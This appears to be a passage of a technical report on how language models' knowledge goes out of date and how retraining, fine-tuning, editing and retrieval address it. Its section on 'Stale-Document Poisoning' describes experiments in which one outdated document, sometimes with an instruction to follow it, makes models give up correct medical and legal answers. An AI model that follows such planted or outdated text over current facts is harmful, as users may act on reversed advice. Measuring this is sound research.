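*LLMLagBench* tests knowledge of events directly, so it also works on models with secret weights. It has 1,713 questions based on news reports from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. It includes only questions that nobody could reliably have answered before the event, such as when an actor died. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm then looked for dates at which the average score fell.

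| Model | Stated cutoff | Last fall in score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | December 2024 | 1 month |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | September 2023 | 3 months |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | March 2024 | 5 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | June 2024 | 7 months |
| GPT OSS 120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 10 months |

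Asking a model for its own cutoff doesn't help. GPT OSS 120B gave September 2021 as its cutoff, two years before its score fell. It also kept answering about two-thirds of the questions on later events, with an average score of 0.19 out of 2.

Many models' scores fell more than once. Claude Sonnet 4's average dropped from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, long before its final drop to 0.05. At least 13 models from nine developers had a drop between 12 and 26 February 2023. The paper suggests that an initial round of training ended at the first drop and that later rounds added less, but nine developers are unlikely to have ended a round in the same fortnight. A change in the questions, or in web data that all the developers used, is a more likely explanation. The last drop is better evidence than the earlier ones of when a model's knowledge ends.

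### The average share that has expired

For a model in service today, a reasonable estimate is that its knowledge effectively ended 9 to 27 months ago. This assumes that the model is released four months after its stated cutoff, that its knowledge effectively ends five months before that cutoff, and that it stays in service for 18 months.

At a constant expiry rate *h*, the share of statements out of date at age *t* is 1 − exp(−*ht*). If people ask equally many questions each month from age *a* to age *b*, the share for the whole period is the average of that expression. Integrating exp(−*ht*) from *a* to *b* gives (exp(−*ha*) − exp(−*hb*)) / *h*, and dividing by *b* − *a* gives the average share still valid. So

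average expired share = 1 − (exp(−*ha*) − exp(−*hb*)) / (*h*(*b* − *a*)).

For posts that people hold for four years on average, *h* is 0.25 a year. With *a* = 0.75 years and *b* = 2.25 years, the two exponentials are 0.829 and 0.570. Their difference, 0.259, divided by 0.25 × 1.5, is 0.691, so 31% of the statements about who holds these posts are out of date. (The share at the middle of the period, 18 months, is also 31%. For rates like these, the midpoint is a good shortcut.)

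The next table applies the formula to rates from medicine and from positions whose holders change. The first range of ages fits a current model if its knowledge extends to the stated cutoff, and the last range fits GPT-4o.

| Kind of statement | Expiry rate, per year | Ages 4 to 16 months | Ages 9 to 27 months | Ages 10 to 39 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions about liver disease (half-life 45 years) | 1.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
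| "This new drug has had no major safety event" | 3.7% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Single guideline recommendations | 6.3% | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| Systematic reviews (half-life 5.5 years) | 12.6% | 10% | 17% | 22% |
| Holders of posts, four years on average | 25% | 19% | 31% | 39% |
| Head coaches, if clubs replace them every 18 months | 67% | 42% | 62% | 71% |

How much of a model's knowledge is out of date depends far more on the kind of statement than on the age of the model. The fastest rate in the table is more than 40 times the slowest, while the average age in the last range is about two and a half times that in the first.

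An effective cutoff earlier than the stated one can still make a large difference for facts that change quickly. For a model with a stated age of 4 to 16 months, a ten-month lag like that of GPT OSS 120B raises the out-of-date share for four-year posts from 19% to 34%.

A model's use also probably declines over time, since many people switch to a newer model when one comes out. If use falls steadily to zero as the model's knowledge ages from 9 to 27 months, that knowledge is on average 15 months old when someone asks a question, instead of 18. The figure for systematic reviews then falls from 17% to 14.5%.

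The formula is least reliable when facts expire in clusters or the rate of expiry changes. For the 100 most-mentioned open problems in mathematics, the old half-life of 100 years gives an expired share of 1% over ages 9 to 27 months, while the rate of late 2026 gives 67%.

### Why these shares are not error rates

When guideline recommendations are 9 to 27 months old, 9% need an update, but far fewer are wrong. If one in 25 of those expired recommendations has been reversed, as in the Spanish data, about 0.4% of all recommendations would now be the reverse of current advice. Panels at NICE replaced about 1% of recommendations a year, or 1.5% over 18 months, the middle of that age range. Counting only the liver conclusions that specialists judged false, not those they judged obsolete, gives 1.2%. All three estimates are close to 1%, so for broad medical advice, most of what a model learned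 correctly will still be right when people use it.

The formula also assumes that all of the model's answers are current at its cutoff. Some are already out of date by then, because older editions and versions outnumber newer ones in the training text. If a share *s* is out of date at the cutoff and a share *V* of the rest stays valid on average, the total share out of date is 1 − (1 − *s*)*V*. If *s* is 5%, the figure for systematic reviews rises from 17% to 21%.

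Gaps in a model's knowledge reduce the share of its answers that are stale, since an answer that was never right can't become stale. Suppose a model knows who holds 60% of a set of four-year posts at its cutoff and invents the rest. Between 9 and 27 months after the cutoff, about 41% of its answers are correct, 19% are stale and 40% were never right. For obscure organisations, more recent training data might therefore correct fewer errors than better coverage would.

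A model may also get a few new developments right by luck or inference, as GPT-4 did with some of the new hepatitis B advice.

### Which questions people ask

A model's overall stale share is the average of the stale shares for each kind of question, weighted by how often people ask that kind. The table applies the shares for ages 9 to 27 months to two invented mixes of questions.

| Mix of questions | Never expire | Half-life 45 years | Half-life 5.5 years | Four-year posts | Out of date overall |
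|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly settled subjects | 70% | 20% | 7% | 3% | 2.6% |
| More current subjects | 40% | 30% | 15% | 15% | 7.9% |

The total triples even though the model and the expiry rates stay the same. In the first mix, a tenth of the questions account for more than four-fifths of the outdated answers. To get a realistic figure, a developer would have to sample real questions and sort them by how fast their answers change.

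Tests of outdated knowledge can't supply that mix. *DyKnow* covered only leaders, athletes and organisations, and the EBU asked only about the news, so nearly every answer could change. A random sample of everything a model knows would include too few such answers, because most of that knowledge changes slowly and people seldom ask about much of it.

People also ask more about a fact when it has just changed. Few people need to check who the pope is in an ordinary year, but many do in the weeks after a conclave. If 31% of a set of posts have new holders and people ask about those three times as often as about the others, 57% of the model's answers will be out of date. A calculation that gives every fact equal weight will therefore tend to underestimate how often a model's answers about news are out of date, though many questions about news go to products that can search the web.

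Writing and editing tasks lower the overall share, because many need no facts from the model. But a request that looks unrelated to facts can still produce an outdated answer, as many programming tasks in the *YUL* study did.

### Which fields carry the most risk

The risk per question is roughly the chance that the answer is out of date, times the chance that nobody notices in time, times the harm if someone acts on it. Researchers have measured only the first of these, and only for some fields, so the ranking below is based partly on judgement. It assumes an ordinary user with no specialist tools.

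| Rank | Kind of answer | How often stale at ages 9 to 27 months | Harm | Chance of noticing in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety of recently approved drugs | About 5% for major events, far more for a full list of risks | Can be fatal | Low |
| 2 | Legal deadlines and formal requirements | No measured rate, probably a few per cent | Often permanent loss of a right | Low |
| 3 | Security of software versions | High, even at the cutoff | From none to a serious break-in | Low without an automatic check |
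| 4 | Doses of established drugs | No measured rate, probably low | Can be fatal | Moderate |
| 5 | Benefits of treatments | 2% to 17% | Usually moderate | Low |
| 6 | Holders of posts | About 31% | Usually small | High for famous posts |
| 7 | Functions in software libraries | Varies by library | Lost time | Very high |

**Drug safety.** Posts produce about six times as many outdated answers as major drug safety events do. Even if people were equally likely to miss either kind of error, drug safety would be the larger risk if its errors did more than six times as much harm on average, and a missed drug warning can easily do that. The danger is greatest for new drugs, especially psychiatric ones.

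A list of all of a drug's known risks goes out of date even faster. Drugs with standard approval had an average of 0.68 safety-related label changes a year. If every drug were equally likely to have a label change, an average of about 62% of labels would have changed since a model's training data ended, for models whose knowledge is 9 to 27 months old. The true share is lower, because some drugs have many changes and others have none. Most of the changes are less serious than a boxed warning.

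A patient would have no reason to doubt the old answer, because the side effects it lists are real and only the new one is missing. *LLMLagBench* describes a similar case, in which Llama 3.1 70B was asked indirectly whether 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in factory workers called for action. Its answer relied on older, less protective US standards and expressed no doubt. It left out the limit that the European Union had set at exactly that level in February 2024, after the model's cutoff. The answer also confuses jurisdictions, because even a current US standard would not settle the question for a European factory.

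**Legal deadlines.** French lawmakers amend about a fifth of the tax code's articles each year, so about 28% of them would have been amended at these ages. Few of those changes affect a deadline, so the chance that a particular deadline is out of date is much smaller. The harm is high because missing a deadline can permanently end a claim, and the user may not learn of the mistake until a court rejects the claim.

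The harm an outdated fact does depends partly on the direction of the change. If lawmakers shorten an appeal period from 30 days to 14, someone who relies on the old rule may appeal too late. If they lengthen it from 14 days to 30, most people who follow the old rule lose nothing by acting early. But someone who first asks on day 20 may conclude that it is too late and give up, in which case nobody ever finds the error.

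**Security versions.** Outdated answers are most common in this field. Wang and colleagues found them in around half of tasks, which is too high an estimate for code in general, but even a much lower rate would be a concern because the programs still run normally. Security versions would rank first if the ranking counted only how often answers are outdated and how easily the errors go unnoticed. They rank third because many flaws never lead to an attack and a free scanner can check the versions against a public list in seconds. For a company that runs a scanner automatically, this field can rank near the bottom of the table, whereas patients have no comparable check on a drug's risks.

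A wrong dose can do as much harm as a missed warning, but the recommended dose of an established drug seldom changes. One exception came in 2013, when the FDA halved the recommended dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, from 10 mg to 5 mg, because many still had enough of it in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. A model whose knowledge predated the change would have told women to take twice the new dose. A doctor or pharmacist may catch such an error when a drug is prescribed, and the label usually states the dose. Those safeguards are weaker when people take leftover pills or buy drugs without a prescription.

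A model may also get a dose wrong for reasons other than outdated information, such as confusing two forms of a drug. These errors could easily outnumber the outdated doses, so a recent training cutoff is little reassurance that a dose is correct.

Outdated advice about a treatment's benefit is hard to notice, but revisions usually make the estimated benefit somewhat larger or smaller. This kind of error ranks below outdated dosing advice because slightly overstating a treatment's benefit seldom causes sudden harm. The few outright reversals are more serious and belong nearer the top of the ranking.

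Posts have the highest measured rate in the table, but almost anyone will notice if a model names the wrong pope. A wrong name for the director of a local charity is harder to spot, but it usually leads only to a misaddressed letter. The harm is greater when the answer is used in something else, such as a bank form that needs the name of a company's current director. A missing library function is last because the program stops and the programmer learns of the error at once, usually before anyone else uses the code.

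## Retraining and other ways of updating the weights

The most direct way to update a model's stored knowledge is to replace the model. If its knowledge is *L* months old at launch and a successor arrives *D* months later, the age rises steadily from *L* to *L* + *D*. The average is therefore

average knowledge age = *L* + *D*/2.

For current models, nine months is a reasonable value for *L*, counting from the effective cutoff. The table compares it with a lag of four months.

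| Lag before launch | Time between releases | Average knowledge age | Expired, half-life 5.5 years | Expired, four-year posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 12 months | 15 months | 15% | 27% |
| 9 months | 3 months | 10.5 months | 10% | 20% |
| 9 months | 1 month | 9.5 months | 9% | 18% |
| 4 months | 12 months | 10 months | 10% | 19% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 5.5 months | 6% | 11% |

With a nine-month lag, releasing quarterly instead of yearly lowers the expired share for systematic reviews only from 15% to 10%. Cutting the lag to four months would achieve the same reduction with one launch a year. The formula also assumes that everyone switches on launch day and that each release has a later cutoff than the one before, but Claude Fable 5.2's cutoff was no later than its predecessor's.

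About four of the nine months fall between the stated cutoff and launch, while the developer filters the text, trains a base model on it, trains that model to behave as an assistant, and tests the result. The other five arise because the web has more old text than recent text. Faster engineering doesn't shorten those five months, though giving recent text more weight in training might.

### Starting again or continuing

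Full retraining starts from random weights and uses old and new text together. Continued training updates the existing weights using newer text, which takes less compute but can damage knowledge from earlier training.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared continued training with retraining from scratch. They sorted web pages from May 2013 to July 2024 into 114 monthly batches and trained a model with three billion weights on one batch after another. They also trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart. Training the seven took 1,160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total, 2.6 times as many as the continued run.

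Continued training worked about as well as retraining when half of the text used in each month's training came from earlier months, a method called replay, and the training steps became smaller over the years. The resulting model predicted old web text as well as the retrained models did, and current text slightly better. But it had an advantage on current text because it was never more than a month out of date, while a retrained model could be two years old. When both had seen the same amount of text up to the same date, the retrained model did better.

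Without replay, the model's perplexity on older pages was 8.5% higher than that of a model trained on all the months at once. Li and colleagues also tried two penalties for moving too far from the previous month's model. One made no difference to forgetting, and the other reduced it but also made the model learn less from new text. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. In their mathematical analysis of a one-layer model, such penalties change how fast the weights move but not the tendency to forget, whereas replay changes where the weights end up.

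Replay hurts performance in fields that change quickly. It improved predictions of answers about mathematics and of the manual for NumPy, a library from the 2000s. It worsened predictions of programming answers and of the manual for PyTorch, a machine-learning library released in 2016, after the replayed pages from 2013 were written. Using a single replay setting for a whole model therefore protects performance in slow-changing fields but somewhat weakens it in the fast-changing fields that most need the update.

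The order of the original training text matters too. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained small models on invented biographies of people who changed university and employer between 2000 and 2024. Models trained on the records in date order later needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a changed or new fact than models trained on them in shuffled order. But the date-ordered models did poorly on questions about earlier years, which would be a serious fault in a legal assistant that has to apply the law of 2017.

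### What continued training gains and loses

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the method on six existing open models. They trained each model on educational web pages collected after its cutoff, then asked it questions drawn from daily news. The table shows how many true-or-false answers switched, as a percentage of all questions in each period.

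| Model | After cutoff, wrong to right | After cutoff, right to wrong | Before cutoff, wrong to right | Before cutoff, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 25.3% | 13.1% | 26.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.6% | 15.6% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 21.5% | 16.7% | 20.0% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.1% | 13.2% | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 14.2% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 11.8% | 7.7% | 10.2% |

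Five of the six models improved on events after their cutoff. Average scores on 13 tests of general ability changed by at most one percentage point. But across all the settings the researchers tried, a model lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one it gained.

Some of those losses come from guessing rather than forgetting. A model that guessed at random on true-or-false questions before and after training would switch a quarter of its answers from right to wrong and another quarter from wrong to right. On multiple-choice questions about new events, where guessing matters less, between 1% and 8% of answers went from right to wrong.

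Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in these collections were new, so the models trained again on much of what they had learned before, which limited the forgetting. This kind of replay also retrains models on old editions that are still online.

The extra training takes little compute. Öncel and colleagues used one machine with eight graphics processors and found that six billion tokens of good text worked nearly as well as 40 billion of lower quality. Llama 3.1 8B was originally trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 2,500 times the six billion. But it gained much less from the extra training than OLMo 2 7B, which was originally trained on just over four trillion. The researchers suspect that heavy initial training makes a model harder to update. If so, the largest commercial models may gain less too. The two families also differ in design and data, so the comparison can't show whether the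 initial training is the cause.

The researchers recommend adding new text before a model is trained as an assistant, so updating a finished product means repeating that training. The models retained the new knowledge through the first stage, which trains on example answers. The second stage, which trains on people's preferences between answers, increased the gains in OLMo 2 7B and slightly reduced them in Llama 3.1 8B.

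### Why new text leaves the old answer in place

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then rewrote every training sentence with a different answer and continued training. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked whether the old answer was correct, they still answered yes, as they did for the new one.

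Training on sentences that name the new cure makes the old name, Hoibalbali, less likely in the same place, because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to one. But the next word after a question such as "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" is "yes" or "no", and training on the new sentences doesn't teach the model to answer "no".

Real updates have the same gap. Davidson and colleagues point out that a new fact seldom comes with a statement that the old one is wrong. A model might therefore give 40 as the starting age for breast-cancer screening but agree with a user who asks whether it is 50. Text that states the change, such as "40, no longer 50", would supply the missing correction.

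A model can keep traces of a fact it seems to have forgotten. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 20 invented facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement, the model afterwards answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. Among the facts on which the model trained with repeated statements failed every question, the typical statement still kept 69% of the boost in probability it had gained from training.

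When O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, it correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first if they taught the ten by repetition, and 44% to 48% if they used varied examples. How they had taught the first fact hardly mattered. A developer can therefore lose careful updates by making a careless one later.

### Fine-tuning on changed facts

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, often question-and-answer pairs. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the paid fine-tuning services for five OpenAI and Google models. When questions required recognising a fact in new wording or applying it, the models averaged 37% for new facts and 19% for changed ones. Google's two models learned almost nothing, which pulls both averages down.

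The best model, GPT-4o mini, repeated 96% of the changed medical recommendations when asked the training questions, but applied only 54% of them to patient cases. GPT-4o learned that routine vaccination against the respiratory virus RSV now starts at age 75 instead of 60. When asked about a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60.

A fine-tuned model can also attach a fact to the wrong date. After learning that it was 103 degrees Fahrenheit at the first pitch in Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024, one model gave the same temperature for 8 September 2030.

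These models are old, and the training may have been too narrow. Wu and colleagues mostly taught each fact with one question and answer. In the experiment with invented facts, a model trained on repeated statements could often state a fact without being able to use it. The gap between those two abilities was 26 to 28 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples. The software changes in *FineTuneBench* were also made-up function names, which may be harder to learn than a real change that other text supports.

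A more thorough method generates many documents about one fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and trains on all of them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that, without extra precautions, the model also brings up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

Fine-tuning is also becoming harder to buy. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. Customers who relied on it to add facts will have to wait for a newer model, move to an open one or put the facts in the prompt.

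### Editing a single fact

Editing methods change individual facts without a training run over new text. The best known, ROME and MEMIT, treat certain layers of the network as a lookup table. A layer's weights *W* turn a pattern *k*, which represents a subject such as "NATO", into a pattern *v*, which carries facts about that subject. Both methods calculate a small change *Δ* so that (*W* + *Δ*)*k* leads to the new answer, while affecting what the model says about other subjects as little as possible.

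An edit of this kind doesn't change everything that depends on the fact. Suppose a developer edits a model so that it names Mark Rutte instead of Jens Stoltenberg as the head of NATO. The model may still give the nationality of NATO's head as Norwegian. It may also answer "prime minister of the Netherlands" when asked what job Rutte holds, because that question starts from the pattern for "Rutte", which the edit didn't change.

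*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that weight-editing methods average less than 50% on a test of the consequences of edited facts. That average may overstate their ability. *PropMEND* (2025) found that in 31.9% of the test's questions about consequences, the answer appears word for word in the edited fact, so a model can answer correctly by copying.

Editing also leaves the old fact in the network. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that different edits have in common. By switching off 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer, they made three models prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of edits they had not used to choose the weights. They conclude that an edit produces a signal strong enough to drown out the old fact, and that this is why the model misses the consequences of the new one. The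 reversals are good evidence for the first claim. The second is plausible, but a model could also miss a consequence because it stores the related fact elsewhere.

Later training can undo an edit. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning erases edited facts more easily than facts from the original training, probably because an edit is stored in one layer while the original knowledge is spread over many. The model may then give a new wrong answer instead of returning to its old one. In an example from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), a developer's edit changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

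Editing also fails at the scale that real updates require. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built 506,035 questions from five months of changes to Wikidata. ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred edits. Keeping track of who holds 10,000 posts, each changing hands every four years on average, would take about 2,500 edits a year.

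Ordinary fine-tuning kept working through more updates. Thede and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It worked well for about 100,000 updates and then declined, but blending each new set of additional weights with the previous ones prevented most of the forgetting. Many of the Wikidata changes added old facts that had been missing, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's teacher, so the test shows more about adding facts than about replacing expired ones.

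Some researchers are trying to reduce forgetting by giving a model a large bank of memory slots and updating only the few that a new fact uses. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), a model trained this way on 1,000 trivia facts learned more of them than with LoRA or full fine-tuning, and forgot much less of what it already knew. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) added such slots to an existing model, though one with only half a billion weights.

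### Copies that nobody replaces

A developer can replace a model on its own servers but not the copies that people have downloaded. The owner of a copy has to install a newer model or train the existing one further. The experiments on continued training show that one well-equipped machine is enough for a model with eight billion weights, but GPT OSS 120B is about 15 times that size. Some developers also publish only the finished assistant, without the base model from which an update would ideally start.

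Devices without a regular internet connection have a further delay. If a device installs the newest available model every *U* months, its average knowledge age is *L* + *D*/2 + *U*/2. With a nine-month lag, quarterly releases and a yearly visit from a technician, that is 16.5 months, so the device's knowledge is older on average than that of an online user who gets yearly releases. LoRA could help, because the additional weights fit in a small file and the owner can remove them if something goes wrong.

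### Medical software and changes approved in advance

In the United States, a company that significantly changes an authorised medical device generally has to apply to the FDA again, as the consultancy McDermott+ explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the company get approval for certain changes in advance. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and issued a new version in August 2025.

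The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's application, and the company can then make the changes the plan covers without applying again. Other changes can still require a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The FDA's guidance covers all three main routes to market, including the one for the highest-risk devices, but it is not legally binding.

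A company can't know in advance what a guideline panel will decide, but it could plan how to handle revisions. It might propose to add revised recommendations every quarter, test the software on a fixed set of patient cases, and release the update only if no important answer gets worse. It is easier to promise this for a separate table of recommendations than for a language model, because further training can alter the model's answers on any subject.

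The main argument for keeping a tested version of a model is that an update may bring new faults. A hospital that has checked a model knows some of its faults and can train staff to look out for them. Average scores can hide what an update changes. On true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff, Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same after continued training, but one in six of its answers had switched.

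How long a hospital can safely wait to update its model depends on the field. General treatment advice changes slowly enough that a careless update could easily do more harm than a year's delay. Waiting a year is much harder to defend when the information concerns the safety of new drugs.

A company whose software runs on another developer's model may not be able to keep the version it tested. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before retiring a model, partly so customers can test the replacement, and it may let some of them pay for continued access. Six months is little time to repeat a clinical validation, so a manufacturer that needs a fixed version has good reason to choose a model whose weights it can keep.

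## Looking facts up when the question is asked

A model that can search can give a new answer without being retrained. It writes a query and answers from the documents that come back, but its weights still contain the old answer.

Suppose a 42-year-old American asks a chatbot whether she is old enough for routine breast-cancer screening. The recommended starting age fell from 50 to 40 in 2024. Even with retrieval available, the answer can go wrong at four points. The model may say that screening starts at 50 without searching. It may search but find a page from 2016. It may find the 2024 advice and still answer 50. Or it may give the right age but leave out an exception, such as the different advice for women at especially high risk.

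### When models search

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is based on the chat histories of 613 people who used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek. ChatGPT searched the web for 6% of its users' messages and Claude for 3%. Many messages need no search, and some of the histories go back to 2023, when searching was rarer. The share of messages that led to a search has risen over time on all four services. On ChatGPT, travel questions led to searches more often than health questions, although an outdated answer about a drug can do far more harm than one about travel.

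The researchers then sent the same 1,000 opening messages to one model from each company. GPT-5.3-chat ran a search for 14% of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash for 58%, Grok 4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Half of the messages had led to a search in the original ChatGPT conversations, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

Developers' instructions explain part of the difference. When o4-mini was given the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its rate fell from 63% to 48%. But GPT-5.3-chat's rate rose only from 14% to 17% with o4-mini's instructions, so most of the difference between the two comes from the models themselves.

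A test of whether models search when they need to has to use questions they can't answer without searching. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) wrote 288 questions, such as who currently runs a company, whose answers had all changed after the models' training cutoffs. The four models tested in August 2026 could search up to twice per question. For comparison, Kale ran a fixed procedure that always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results.

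| Model | Searched | Correct with its own search | Correct with the fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 71% | 91% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 66% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 61% | 85% |

Every answer given without a search was wrong, and these answers made up 18% to 40% of each model's errors. The remaining errors came after a search.

Kale's questions used the present tense and words such as "currently", which are hints that the answer may be recent. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* by Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) reports that models searched more often when a question contained such a hint. They wrote 200 questions from news articles published on two days in November 2025, after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 mini searched for 98% of the questions that contained a hint, such as a year or "recent", and 82% of those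 that didn't. The rates were 99% and 77% for Grok 4 Fast, and 34% and 2% for Mistral Small.

Mistral Small skipped the search for 152 questions and chose "not enough information" for 90 of them, though it could have looked them up. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. It may have searched less because it was instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini didn't receive that instruction because of an error in the test program.

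These questions were about new events, for which a model has no stored answer. A changed fact may be harder to spot because the model already has a plausible answer. For example, someone who asks for the usual dose of a sleeping pill gives no hint that the dose has changed. Neither study tested questions like that.

Information a model has looked up can also go out of date during a long conversation. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) compared models' decisions to use a tool with people's judgements about whether enough time had passed to justify using one. Without timestamps on the messages, OpenAI's and Qwen's models mostly didn't use the tool. Adding timestamps helped some models but often made models use the tool more even when people thought it unnecessary.

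### When the search finds an old document

Kale's annotators read a sample of the answers that were still wrong after a search. For three of the four models, a poor query caused 39% to 45% of the failures and poor or outdated sources caused 40% to 48%. In the remaining 11% to 16%, the model had found the right information but didn't use it correctly. (The percentages for GPT-5 add up to 107%, so they are left out here.)

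*HoH* (2025), a test of retrieval with outdated passages, found that these passages lowered models' accuracy even when the current passage was also provided. Models did worse with only outdated passages than with no relevant passage.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often an old document makes a model abandon a correct answer. They collected 317 reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For each reversal, they wrote a question, the current answer, the old answer and a short document supporting each answer. They first asked the question without a document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with the old document and counted how often the answer became wrong.

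With neutral wording that gave only the document's year and recommendation, Llama 3.1 8B lost 16 of 53 correct medical answers (30%) and Qwen2.5 7B lost 19 of 51 (37%). The researchers then added an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. Each model lost another 19 answers, which raised the total share lost to 66% for Llama and 75% for Qwen.

A model that follows an old document under that instruction is doing what it was told, so the neutral rates are a better guide to how easily old text misleads it. But the instruction is realistic, because a company that gives a chatbot its own documents wants them to override the model's memory. Customers can then get outdated answers if the company's documents are old, even though the instruction protects them from outdated information in the model's memory.

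The next table shows the share of correct answers lost when the instruction was given. The old document was also labeled "most current". GPT-5.5 probably received the same wording.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
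| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

Medicine has the highest rate for every model. This may be because a replaced medical recommendation still sounds sensible, whereas a model has seen many recent programs that use a new function instead of the one it replaced.

Newer and larger models aren't clearly better at resisting old documents. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every field without help, but it lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one old document. It did better outside medicine, but the software and policy figures come from only 18 and 15 questions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a similar result for GPT-5.2. On questions meant to be answered from memory, the model's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible text that contradicted the right answer. These tests include no model newer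 than GPT-5.5, which dates from April 2026.

The rates probably overstate the danger of an ordinary web search, which returns several pages, because the old document in this test was a single line with nothing to contradict it. The test is closer to a search of a hospital's or company's document store that contains one old version nobody has removed.

### Why a date isn't enough

An obvious remedy is to show the model how old the document is. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 reversals for which an official source showed when the earlier advice stopped applying. They gave the model the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question, so the advice was still valid in one version and out of date in the other. A model that used the dates correctly would switch answers in all 50 pairs.

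With dates alone, Qwen2.5 72B made the switch in 6 of the 50 pairs and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the researchers added a statement of when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 pairs. Llama switched in 47 when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. The two smaller models improved much less.

The poor result with dates alone is partly reasonable, because a document's age doesn't show whether its advice still applies. A guideline from 2019 may still be in force in 2026, while one from 2024 may already have been replaced, so a model has to know about the replacement or find it. If the model is told when the advice ended, it only has to compare two dates. The hard part is getting someone to record the end date. Legislatures usually publish one, but an old web page about a treatment rarely has it.

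A model can also doubt a document when asked about it and still follow it when answering. When the researchers asked whether each of the 87 outdated medical documents was current, Qwen2.5 7B labelled 76 "uncertain". Those 76 included the documents for 49 questions that it had answered correctly without help. The researchers also asked these 49 questions in separate prompts that included the document and an instruction to follow it, but not the model's verdict. The model gave the old advice for 33 of them. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated documents "superseded", but it gave 39 of the 87 current ones the same label.

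Software can also favour newer documents before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues built a collection with one current and two outdated documents per question, then ranked the results by

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing earlier advice.

When the dates were correct, this lowered the failure rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points compared with ranking by similarity alone, but the rate stayed above 50% in all four comparisons. For GPT-4o on legal questions, the failure rate fell from 70% to 61%. The gains were small without dates, and the ranking never selected the current document when the dates were wrong.

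The recency score may be too weak to rank a newer edition of the same advice above an older one. It runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. If the collection spans 30 years, being five years newer adds only about 0.08 to a document's total score, which a slightly closer match in wording can cancel out. The date filter that Prior and colleagues used for German law worked much better because it removed every provision not in force on the relevant day.

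### When memory wins over a current document

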